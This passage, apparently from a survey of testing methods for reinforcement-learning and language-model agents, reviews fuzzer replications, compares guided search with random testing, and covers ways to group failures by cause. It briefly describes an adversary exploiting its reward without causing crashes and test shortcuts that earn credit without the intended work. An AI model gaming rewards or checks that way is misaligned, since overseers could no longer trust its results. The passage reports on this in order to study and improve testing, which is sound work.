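4. The test oracle is sound, so the search learns to produce real failures.

The refund agent satisfies the first premise. It fails in 12 of its 32 configurations, or 37.5%. If a tester takes one of those 12 and moves one setting to a neighbouring value, the agent fails in 40 of the 52 possible cases, or 77%. But in 24 of those 40, only the date format or the delay has changed, and neither affects whether the agent fails. Excluding these changes, the share falls to 16 of 28, or 57%. So part of the higher failure rate comes from near copies of failures the tester already has.

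### The replication of MDPFuzz

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures than the same fuzzer without density estimates, which measure how familiar a run is. They did not compare either version with random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked the result by running the original program, with and without repairs, and then rebuilding the method from its published description.

The program had faults beyond its departures from the published density calculation:

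- In the game where three agents move to landmarks, the pool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed during the run, so the pool filled up with final states, in which the agents had already succeeded or crashed.
- In the same game, the program perturbed each state to measure its sensitivity, but then ran the unperturbed state again.
- In BipedalWalker, a simulation of a two-legged robot, about 20% of mutations left the state unchanged because someone had disabled a check.
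- The comparison version without density estimates existed only for BipedalWalker. It still calculated the densities it didn't use, which slowed it down.

Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues created the comparison version by switching off a single condition in MDPFuzz. If so, that version still spent the computing time that guidance requires, without getting the benefit. After the repairs, the version without density found more failures in three of the four original environments. Outside the driving simulator CARLA, it usually needed less than 6 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12.

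The rebuilt version covered seven environments and gave each method 5,000 tests. The fuzzers had to use 1,000 of these to fill their starting pools. MDPFuzz without density always found at least as many failures as the full version, including 175% more in the aircraft collision-avoidance task ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Density calculations more than doubled the total running time everywhere except CARLA, where each run is slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of values for two of the density models' settings and found none that made the calculations worthwhile.

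This result is evidence against using density estimates but not against guidance in general, because the simpler fuzzer still favours sensitive starting states and keeps mutants that lower the reward. Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven environments.

The exception was Lunar Lander, in which a policy lands a spacecraft. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested 4 million evenly spaced starting forces and found that the failures clustered in certain regions, so the first premise held. The fuzzers still did no better than random testing. The policy fails only about 0.5% of the time, so 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures. One possible explanation, which the replication didn't test, is that neither fuzzer puts failing states in its pool, so either one can come across a dense region of failures without staying there.

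### The replication of MORLOT

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) reported in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* that MORLOT, an adversary that changes a self-driving car's surroundings during a run, was significantly more effective and efficient than random search. They tested it in CARLA on a driving system called TransFuser. MORLOT controls the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and tries to make TransFuser break six requirements, such as keeping to its lane and avoiding collisions.

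Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with 20 four-hour trials on each of three routes. In the original code they found a setting, at first undocumented, that determined the test oracle, the rule for detecting collisions. By default, the program counted a collision for random testing only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. It missed many collisions because this distance was often still slightly above zero when the simulator's sensors registered them. For MORLOT, the program set the distance to zero whenever a sensor registered a collision.

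| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, with sensors | Random testing, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Under the default setting, MORLOT appears to find three to five times as many violations per trial, on average, as random testing. With the sensors on, the two averages are within 7% of each other on every route, and the number of requirements violated did not differ significantly.

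Giamattei and colleagues identified two reasons why MORLOT had learned so little. First, it stored what it learned in a table with one row per situation, and identified each situation by 19 measurements, most of them continuous. It almost never encountered the same situation twice, so it could rarely use what it had stored. Second, it always pursued the unbroken requirement with the highest current reward. After breaking the easy requirements, it spent the rest of its time trying to cause collisions with fixed objects such as road signs, which no method managed in any trial.

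Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the adversary's table with a neural network, so it could apply experience from one situation to similar ones. They also had it try to break only one requirement, avoiding the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes. On the straight route, its first collision came about an hour earlier on average. The researchers chose this requirement because the earlier trials had shown that it could be broken on every route, which a tester starting from scratch wouldn't know.

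On the left-turn route, the redesigned adversary did worse than random testing because its reward favored the wrong behavior. It earned a small reward at every step for bringing the front car closer to the tested car and a very large one for a collision. Collisions were rare, so it learned to steer the front car back toward the tested one, which shortened the distance without causing a crash. Random testing did well there because an obstacle stood straight ahead of the starting point. Random steering commands mostly cancelled out, so the front car drove into the obstacle and blocked the lane, and the tested car hit it.

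### Five fuzzers and random testing under the same conditions

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per environment, with five trials and its creators' recommended settings. The environments were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, BipedalWalker and CARLA. The tested policies failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of 1,000 random configurations, respectively.

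A crash counted only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task in the same configuration. This second policy, which works like the reference solver in a regret calculation, failed in 2.5% of the random configurations in CARLA and in none of those in the two simpler environments. The check is conservative because it discards a real fault whenever both policies fail.

The researchers used the updated version of MDPFuzz from the replication. They still call it MDPFuzz, but they describe it as lightweight and guided by sensitivity, which suggests it is the variant without density estimates. The other fuzzers were CureFuzz, quality-diversity search, Li and colleagues' diffusion model, and SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs.

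The table shows the average number of valid, unique crashes, with the hit rate in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
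| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but its lead over random testing in MountainCar was only 2%. Random testing came second in the two simpler environments, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it, and fourth in CARLA. The CARLA results are less certain because they varied widely between trials. MDPFuzz averaged 291 with a standard error of about 72, and quality-diversity search averaged 195 with a standard error of about 59, so quality-diversity search's lead over random testing could easily be chance.

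Two of the low counts partly reflect early stopping. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard starting configurations aggressively and ran out of them within 4 hours in MountainCar and 8 hours in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker trial, the same as the number of starting configurations, so it may discard each one after its first crash.

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if they differ in either the starting state or the path the agent took. Two nearly identical falls by the robot therefore count as two crashes, so the totals don't show how many separate faults each method found.

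### Tests times hit rate

In BipedalWalker, random testing found more crashes than quality-diversity search because it ran more than three times as many tests. Random testing ran 444,764 tests, of which 1.81% found a crash, while quality-diversity search ran 131,919, of which 5.56% did.

| BipedalWalker, 12 hours | Tests | Time per test | Hit rate | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 0.10 seconds | 1.81% | 8,026 |
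| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 0.12 seconds | 3.32% | 11,945 |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 0.33 seconds | 5.56% | 7,330 |

In the same amount of time, a guided search finds more failures than random testing if it increases the hit rate (the share of tests that find a failure) by a larger factor than the time per test. In BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search had 3.1 times the hit rate of random testing but took 3.4 times as long per test, so it would find slightly fewer failures. MDPFuzz had 1.8 times the hit rate and took only 1.2 times as long, so it would find more.

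The third premise therefore depends on how long the agent takes to run. Quality-diversity search added about 0.23 seconds per test in BipedalWalker. If each of the robot's runs had taken 10 seconds, the search would have added about 2% to the testing time and found about three times as many crashes as random testing. In CARLA, where runs took about 18 seconds, quality-diversity search completed only 9% fewer tests than random testing.

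The hit rate presumably matters more for language-model agents, because each run can take minutes and costs money. If the BipedalWalker hit rates applied, 1,000 runs would find about 18 failures with random testing, 33 with MDPFuzz and 56 with quality-diversity search, but nobody has measured whether they apply. Those rates come from hundreds of thousands of tests, whereas a guided search with only 1,000 runs would use many of them to learn where to look. Both fuzzers usually beat random testing in Mazouni and Gotlieb's 5,000-test comparison, which is closer to this situation.

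If a guided search needs extra agent runs, that overhead doesn't shrink as runs get slower. MDPFuzz needs a second run for each mutant it keeps. If it keeps half of them, it uses 1.5 runs per mutant, so its mutants must fail more than 1.5 times as often as random configurations for it to find more failures in the same number of runs. A search that repeats each configuration five times, because the agent's results vary, can try only a fifth as many configurations with the same number of runs. Some searches also call a language model to write or judge each test, which can cost as much as the agent's own run.

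Which method finds more crashes can also depend on how long the test runs. Kang and colleagues measured how early each method found its crashes by calculating the area under the curve of total crashes over time. In BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search finished with fewer crashes than random testing but had a larger area (54,275 to 48,439). It must therefore have been ahead earlier in the 12 hours, so a tester with less time might have done better with it.

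Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their memory fuzzer, U-Fuzz. Changing the question found failures quickly but began to run out of new variations. Changing the stored memory started slowly, because the program had to build and check a new memory each time, but it kept finding failures that changing the question couldn't reach.

### Variety and overlap

A developer gains little from thousands of copies of the same crash. To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped crashes by their starting configurations and, separately, by what the agent did.

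| Groups of agent behaviour, on average | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes as random testing, but its crashes fell into about a third as many groups of behaviour. Across all three environments, random testing, the diffusion model and quality-diversity search found significantly more varied behaviour than the other three methods. Every method found only two groups in MountainCar.

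Kang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding diverse crash behaviour. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from 8 groups of starting configurations, more than any other method's, but they fell into only 2 groups of behaviour. There was also no statistically significant difference between methods in the variety of starting configurations. The group counts favour methods that find more crashes, since 8,026 crashes have more chances to fall into different groups than 97 do.

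The methods found almost none of the same crash-causing starting configurations. The researchers infer that the methods explore different regions and recommend combining methods, for example by pairing MDPFuzz with quality-diversity search. The low overlap is weak evidence for that inference, because two random samples from a large continuous space would also share almost no starting configurations. The differences in behaviour are better evidence that the methods are complementary.

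### Retraining and monitoring

To test whether the crashes were useful, Kang and colleagues also retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes each method had found, mixed with ordinary experience, and then ran the same method again for 12 hours. They left out CARLA because the training there would have taken more than a month.

| Source of the training crashes | Reduction in crashes found by the same method | Failure rate in 1,000 random configurations (1.6% before) |
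|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Quality-diversity search | 41.5% | 1.9% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | 1.7% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 11.8% | 1.6% |

Quality-diversity search gave the largest improvement on its own test, 41.5%, but the retrained policy did slightly worse in random configurations. It failed in 19 of the 1,000, up from 16 before retraining. Kang and colleagues report that 1.5% were new failures. If that is a share of all 1,000, the policy stopped failing in 12 configurations and started failing in 15. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they give no sign that the policy also improved outside the search's own test.

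Retraining a policy on the crashes found by one method often made it crash more when tested with another. Retraining on CureFuzz's crashes increased the number found by random testing by 47.8%, and retraining on crashes from quality-diversity search increased the number found by MDPFuzz by 30.7%. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number found by every method, by between 2.0% and 79.5%, even though SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes before retraining (85).

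A safety monitor predicts from recent states and actions whether a run is about to fail. The researchers trained monitors on crashes from each method and tested them on crashes from all six. Accuracy ranged from 93% to 100%, both across all monitors and among those trained on crashes from random testing. The false-alarm rate was usually below 1%, with a maximum of 5.16%.

The test was easier than real monitoring. For failed runs, the monitor received the last 25 steps before the crash, when the robot may already have been falling, and for successful runs it received 25 steps from a random point. Crashes made up 30% of the examples, compared with the policy's ordinary failure rate of 1.6%, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use.

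### Language-model agents and applications

Few studies of language-model agents compare guided search with random testing at an equal budget. The available comparisons mostly vary the user's wording or choose among existing tasks, and provide little evidence about altered tool responses. U-Fuzz beat random mutation more than threefold with an equal number of valid runs, but random mutation differs from random testing because it starts from a prepared set of seeds.

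The most extensive comparison with random testing covers assistants that answer questions or carry out simple commands. *STELLAR* (2026) represents a user's request as a list of features, such as the type of restaurant, the politeness and any missing words. An evolutionary algorithm combines and alters these lists, and a language model turns each one into a request. STELLAR's hit rate was on average 2.2 times that of the best baseline on harmful questions and 2.5 times on requests to an in-car navigation assistant.

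*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, covered 18 combinations of application and model, with two hours per method and six trials. It added STELLAR-D, which also rewards requests unlike the failures already found. Six combinations used harmful questions, which are attacks, and the other 12 used ordinary requests to in-car assistants, with each assistant tested on three models.

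| Assistant | Failures, random testing | Failures, STELLAR-D | Groups of failures reached, random testing | Groups of failures reached, STELLAR-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 50 | 89 | 82% | 84% |
| Navigation, BMW | 125 | 143 | 94% | 98% |
| Car controls, open-source | 25 | 56 | 54% | 47% |
| Car controls, BMW prototype | 144 | 149 | 96% | 96% |

The failure counts are averages over the three models. On the first three assistants, the original STELLAR found 1.5 to 4.3 times as many failures as random testing, and more than STELLAR-D. On BMW's car-control prototype, guidance made little difference. To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues drew equal-sized samples of each method's failures. Averaged over all the applications, including the harmful questions, random testing covered 78% of the groups and the original STELLAR 72%. The best diversified version also covered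 78%, and it found more failures than random testing in most cases.

Some of these gains are uncertain because GPT-4o mini judged the responses during the search and also helped decide which tests had failed. Its F1 score was only 0.71 on the navigation requests, and a guided search can drift toward cases the judge gets wrong. The definition of failure was also broad. Any score below 0.75 counted as a failure, and under the published weights, a navigation reply that is fully relevant and offers a good follow-up scores 0.70 if it is as wordy as the scale allows.

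The car-control results are more reliable, because the program compared the car's final state with the requested one and the judge's F1 score for the wording of replies was 0.96. On the open-source version, the original STELLAR still found 3.3 to 4.3 times as many failures as random testing. But a simpler method, which spread its tests over combinations of four features without using the results of earlier tests, found about 57 failures on average, as many as STELLAR-D. So part of the advantage over random testing doesn't require learning from earlier runs.

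*AgenTest* (October 2026) describes a method that writes tests from an agent's business rules, and estimates how many distinct bugs this method and its competitors would expose in the same number of runs. The method led the strongest competitor, IntellAgent, only after more than 44 runs with one model and 178 with another, so a comparison at 40 runs would have given a different result. IntellAgent also generates tests, so beating it doesn't establish an advantage over random testing.

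Selecting from existing tasks is a simpler form of guidance. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) used a language model to estimate how difficult each benchmark task would be, then ran the agent on the tasks expected to be hardest. Running a fifth of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified this way exposed a median of 53.0 failures across agents, compared with 27.4 for random selection. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the figures were 44.0 and 30.3. The difficulty estimates did not help estimate an agent's overall success rate, since a sample of hard tasks makes the agent look worse than it is. The experiment also did not test how to find conditions that make an easy task fail.

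### Which random baseline to use

The term "random testing" doesn't specify how the tester draws the configurations. In the refund example, 37.5% of random tests fail with equal weights and 2.3% with realistic ones. The same guided search, with a hit rate of 40%, finds failures about 17 times as often as random testing with realistic weights, but only slightly more often than random testing with equal weights.

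The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is whether guidance helps, guided search and random sampling should draw on the same configurations, start from the same information and use the same oracle. Runs used to fill a method's pool or measure sensitivity should count toward its budget. A tester who wants to know how often customers encounter the fault needs to sample configurations in realistic proportions, even if this exposes few failures.

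A tester can use one set of runs both to estimate the failure rate and to find more failures. Suppose the tester has 1,000 runs and uses 300 for requests drawn in realistic proportions. The refund agent would fail in about 7 of them, which gives an estimated failure rate of 2.3% with a standard error of about 0.9 points. A fuzzer that accepts failing configurations as seeds can then use the other 700 runs to explore around those 7 failures, but the tester shouldn't include these runs in the estimated rate.

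## Grouping failures by cause

Random testing found 8,026 crashes in the walking robot, but some of them share a cause, so there are fewer than 8,026 problems to fix. The number of problems depends on when two failures count as the same. Developers want one entry per cause, but a search program doesn't record causes, only inputs, actions and outcomes.

### Four ways to count ten reports

Suppose the refund agent has two more faults besides reading only the first page. It gives up after a single error from the payment service, and when a customer mistypes an order number, it refunds the order with the most similar number instead of asking. A search returns ten reports.

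| Report | Configuration | What the agent did | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 orders, pages of 10, fast tool | Looked up orders, issued refund | Wrong order refunded | Read only the first page |
| 3 | 20 orders, pages of 10, slow tool | Looked up orders, issued refund | Wrong order refunded | Read only the first page |
| 4 | 100 orders, pages of 50, fast tool | Looked up orders, issued refund | Wrong order refunded | Read only the first page |
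| 5 | 100 orders, pages of 10, fast tool | Looked up orders, issued refund | Wrong order refunded | Read only the first page |
| 6 | 100 orders, pages of 10, slow tool | Looked up orders, checked refund rules, issued refund | Wrong order refunded | Read only the first page |
| 7 | 100 orders, pages of 50, slow tool | Looked up orders, replied that the order doesn't exist | No refund | Read only the first page |
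| 8 | 5 orders, payment error | Looked up orders, tried refund, gave up | No refund | Gave up after one error |
| 9 | 1 order, payment error | Looked up orders, tried refund, gave up | No refund | Gave up after one error |
| 10 | 5 orders, mistyped order number | Looked up orders, issued refund | Wrong order refunded | Guessed the order number |

The number of distinct failures ranges from two to nine, depending on what two reports must have in common to count as the same failure.

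| Shared feature | Distinct failures | Grouping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 | Splits the first-page fault into six |
| Trajectory | 4 | Puts report 10 with reports 1 to 5, and splits off 6 and 7 |
| Outcome | 2 | Puts report 10 with reports 1 to 6, and report 7 with 8 and 9 |
| Cause | 3 | None, if someone has worked out the causes correctly |

Grouping by outcome gives nearly the right count but puts two of the ten reports under the wrong problem. Two failures share a cause if one narrow change would prevent both. The change must be narrow because a broad one, such as switching to a better model, might prevent all ten. Fetching the remaining pages would prevent reports 1 to 7 and none of the others, so those seven share a cause.

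Runs with different tasks and results can also share a cause. *Taxi* (2026) describes a production search tool that wrongly returned "no matches found" for certain patterns. The agent tried alternatives and often still completed its task, so a count of failed runs would have missed the fault. In another case, a revoked credential caused failures in many unrelated runs.

Automatic grouping usually merges failures that are similar enough, so the number of groups depends on the similarity threshold. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) compares fuzzers by their number of distinct failures. Raising the similarity needed to merge two failures from 0.95 to 0.99 increased one fuzzer's count from 5,910 to 6,590. The method also never merges failures with different outputs, so it would separate report 7 from reports 1 to 6. In the *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*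 (2026), organisers clustered the titles of failure labels. Most clusters held one to three titles, and the result was sensitive to both the threshold and the model that compared the titles.

### Removing the settings that don't matter

A failing configuration contains settings that have nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging removes them by changing parts of the configuration and checking whether the agent still fails. Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced the technique for software, and *DDOR* (2026) applies it to find the smallest part of a prompt that makes a language model refuse a harmless request. The standard algorithm, ddmin, which *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) writes out in full, works as follows when adapted to configurations:

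1. The tester picks a configuration where the agent succeeds and lists the settings that differ in the failing one.
2. The program splits the list in two, applies each part on its own to the succeeding configuration and runs the agent.
3. If the agent fails with one part alone, the program discards the rest of the list and returns to step 2.
4. If no part is enough, the program leaves out one part at a time. If the agent still fails, it discards that part and repeats the process on the remaining list.
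5. If nothing can go, the program splits the list into smaller parts. It stops when the parts are single settings and it can't remove any of them without losing the failure.

Suppose the agent succeeds with 5 orders, pages of 50, month-first dates and a fast tool, and fails with 20 orders, pages of 10, day-first dates and a slow tool. The list of differences, in arbitrary order, is the number of orders, the date format, the page size and the tool's delay.

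| Settings taken from the failing configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders and dates | Succeeds |
| Pages and delay | Succeeds |
| Each of the four alone (4 runs) | Succeeds |
| Dates, pages and delay | Succeeds |
| Orders, pages and delay | Fails, so the date format drops out |
| Orders and delay | Succeeds |
| Orders and pages | Fails, so the delay drops out |

After ten runs, two settings remain, and earlier runs have shown that neither causes the failure alone. Undoing one change at a time would have taken only four runs here. Splitting the list helps more with long inputs because one run can discard half of it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) applies the technique to an elevator system, where a test can cover a whole day with thousands of passenger arrivals.

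The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single setting makes the failure disappear. It isn't always the smallest possible set, and it doesn't necessarily describe the cause. For example, if the failing configuration has 100 orders instead of 20, the first run (100 orders, day-first dates and pages of 50) already fails, and the second run leaves only "100 orders". The reduced set omits page size, which matters in the most common failure. Two reports with the same cause can therefore reduce to different sets of settings.

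Reduction can also switch from one fault to another. *SEDCoT* (2026) gives the example of a program with separate crashes for the inputs "abc" and "ab". If the test checks only whether the program crashes, delta debugging shortens "abc" to "ab" and the developer investigates the wrong crash. In the refund example, a failing request might combine a long order list with a mistyped order number. The mistyped number alone makes the agent refund the wrong order, so reduction could discard the long list. To prevent this, the test has to check that the agent still makes the original mistake, such as never requesting the second page.

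When an agent varies between runs, a single chance success can leave an irrelevant setting in the result. Repeating every run reduces this risk but multiplies the computation. Valle and colleagues instead try removals provisionally and repeat runs only when a decision needs confirming. They tested their methods on the elevator system, whose controller makes random choices, and on a mobile robot in a simulator that can give different results for the same input. The reduced inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because reduction also removed events that added randomness.

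### How ProbeAgent builds and admits tests

Delta debugging starts from a failure and removes whatever isn't needed to reproduce it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model propose a cause, then builds new tasks to test whether the same error returns. The search for failures covered 22 agent configurations, each combining one of 15 models with one of seven scaffolds.

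The search started from 14 tasks in 10 existing benchmarks, on which the agent had to fail an initial trial. A model builds a new test from each task by changing its setting or practical demands, while keeping the question and the required result. Each test has an environment, an instruction, a checker and a reference solution. It goes through three checks before the agent sees it:

1. The program runs the reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail.
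2. It inspects the checker's source for parts that it can't read or that lie outside the test.
3. A separate model session, which can read the test but not change it, looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

The builder gets up to five rounds or 30 minutes per test. Of 1,451 rounds, the first check rejected 349 and the review rejected 638, which is 58% of the 1,102 that had passed the first check. The second check had no separately recorded rejections. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that would earn credit without the intended work. Running a reference solution can't reveal such a shortcut, because the reference solution doesn't take it. In 323 rounds, the checker didn't evaluate what the instruction asked for, and in 255 it enforced a requirement that the instruction never mentioned.

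Huang and colleagues inspected a random sample of 20 admitted tests by hand and found faults in 6. One had a wrong expected answer, and five had an ambiguous output format. With a sample that small, the true share of faulty tests could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The faults may affect few of the results, however, because only 1.9% of 940 classified failures were attributed to formatting and 3.1% to the scaffold.

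### Testing whether an error comes back

When the agent fails a test, a model reads the trajectory and writes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the stage where the error occurred, the trigger and the correction. For the refund agent, the missing action is requesting the next page, the stage is the order lookup, the trigger is a list that spans several pages, and the correction is to request pages until none remain.

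ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. For example, the agent might have to find a library member's oldest loan in a list that spans several pages. The siblings go through the same three checks, and then the same agent attempts them. A judge compares each run with the original explanation and decides whether the same error occurred. A sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in at least one of its runs.

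The researchers had 239 explanations and tested 119 of them within their budget.

| Result | Explanations | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Error recurred in none of at least three siblings | 48 | 40.3% |
| Error recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of at least three siblings | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

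Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, 51% described an error that never recurred. These explanations plausibly accounted for a single run, so a developer who acted on all of them would often fix a problem specific to one task.

The labels are less certain than they may appear. With three siblings and three runs of each, an error that an agent makes in 10% of its runs never appears 39% of the time. An error that it makes in 30% of its runs meets the two-thirds criterion 73% of the time. Recurrence also doesn't show that the trigger matters, because every sibling contains it. An agent that stops early on every kind of task would also stop early on tasks with long lists. To test the trigger, the researchers would need matching tasks without it, such as the same library list on a single page.

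### From explanations to groups

ProbeAgent groups failures by their explanations in five steps:

1. It joins the summary, cause, correction, trigger and stage of each failure into one text, and a model converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It subtracts the average of all these lists, because every text is about an agent failing and they would otherwise all look alike. On 12 hand-labelled failures, this widened the average gap in similarity between matching and non-matching pairs from 0.048 to 0.162.
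3. It links pairs with high similarity, leaves those with low similarity apart and asks a judge about close neighbours in between. It sets the two thresholds from a sample of pairs the judge has labelled. In the sample, the judge must agree with at least 90% of the automatic links and 98% of the automatic separations.
4. It treats connected failures as a group and splits any group that fails a density rule.
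5. A model writes a description that must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. If it can't, the group stays unresolved.

The density rule prevents chains of links from joining dissimilar failures. Suppose failure A is a refund issued after reading one page of orders, B is a report written from one page of search results, and C is a report that the agent never wrote. A and B have a similarity of 0.62, B and C 0.58, and A and C 0.10. The threshold for automatic links was 0.568 in the full data set, so A is linked to B and B to C. Without the density rule, all three would end up in one group although A and C have little in common.

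The rule keeps a group only if the average similarity within it exceeds the highest similarity between any member and any outsider by at least a chosen margin. The average here is 0.43, so if an outsider has a similarity of 0.50 with C, the difference is −0.07 and the group fails. The program then cuts the weakest link, between B and C. A and B have a similarity of 0.62, and their closest outsider is now C, at 0.58, so the difference is 0.04. They stay together if the margin is 0.02 but not if it is 0.05.

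On 961 failures, with a margin of 0.05, the full method produced 505 groups. Without the density rule it produced 23, one of which contained 650 failures. Linking pairs above a single threshold, without asking the judge, produced 500 groups and almost the same accuracy as the full method, so the judge's 7,449 decisions on pairs contributed little.

In the main analysis, which used a margin of 0.02, Huang and colleagues sorted 1,244 failures from 347 environments into 565 groups, 536 of which received a description. One description covers eight failures in which the agent transferred the customer to a person and skipped the closing steps. Another covers five in which the agent kept planning a tool call instead of making it. These descriptions are much more specific than outcome labels. The researchers also sorted 961 failures into eight fixed categories. One category, "incomplete", contained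 264 failures that the method had spread over 163 groups.

### How much the 536 descriptions establish

A failure mode is a set of failures that share a cause, but 361 of the 565 groups (64%) contain only one failure. The descriptions of these groups may be accurate, but they don't describe a pattern. Only 33 groups met the criterion for recurring behaviour when the researchers pooled their members' sibling tests, and 404 had no linked sibling test.

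The number of groups also depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.02, the same 1,244 failures form 659 groups. The tests also had limited variety. In a breakdown covering 16 of the agent configurations, five of the original tasks, including a banking-support dialogue and two data-pipeline repairs, produced about 94% of the groups.

Most of the accuracy figures measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol agrees with itself. The model built and reviewed the tests, explained the failures, judged pairs and wrote the descriptions. The researchers withheld a quarter of the failures, had the model assign each one to a description, then asked it whether the failure shared a cause with the first member of its group. Agreement was 88.5% in the main analysis. On the 961 failures, it was 91.8% with the density rule and 78.0% without it. Failures that matched no description don't count against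 the score, so a method can score well by assigning only the easy ones.

The human check is more independent. Two annotators each saw 30 withheld failures twice, once with the assigned description and once with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. They accepted 28 and 26 of the assigned descriptions (90.0% on average), and each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives (83.3%). However, 25 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 66% and 93%. Where annotators didn't reject the alternative, the grouping may have split one cause into two groups. The annotators also judged whether a description matched what happened in a run, which is easier than judging whether it names the cause.

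### Shared groups and matched replay

Only 27 of the 565 groups contain failures from more than one agent configuration. Closely related configurations shared groups more often. Of nine pairs that differed only in model version or only in scaffold, four shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs (14%). But the nine pairs shared only six groups in total, and several pairs involve the same configuration. The amount of sharing also partly reflects the 0.02 margin, which the researchers chose partly because it produced more shared groups (27 instead of 13).

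Timeouts account for some of the overlap in failure groups between scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of runs under the Terminus 2 scaffold, compared with 12% to 13% under the others. When the researchers counted only completed runs, the number of shared groups fell from two to one for one pair of scaffolds and from one to none for another.

Each configuration also faced tests built during its own search, so the totals don't compare agents fairly. GLM-5 had failures in 35 groups and its successor GLM-5.2 in 6, but this drop is not good evidence of improvement. Huang and colleagues therefore replayed a fixed set of environments with identical settings. After they excluded environments that some configurations couldn't run, each configuration had 18 comparable runs in five environments, and 12 of those runs were in two environments. Failure rates ranged from 22.2% for Kimi K3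 to 94.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. The difference between the two GLM versions was well within chance (p = 0.45), as were the differences in the other reported comparisons of versions or scaffolds. The replay was too small to rule out an improvement from GLM-5 to GLM-5.2.

### Finding the decisive step

Another way to explain a failure is to find the step where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, if the later steps also adjusted to the correction. If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, labeled by three experts.

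The labelling took the experts 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to find the same errors. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. In short logs, which had at most 10 steps, reading the whole log at once found the right step about 13% of the time, while guessing at random would find it about 19% of the time. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method almost always failed to find the step.

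*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter target, the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. It describes a run from Who&When in which the labelled error doesn't meet this definition, because the system recovered by switching to another of its agents and only later made an error it couldn't recover from. Three annotators agreed closely when they labelled the same 30 runs (0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The full dataset has 170 failed runs, each labelled with a critical step and one of nine categories.

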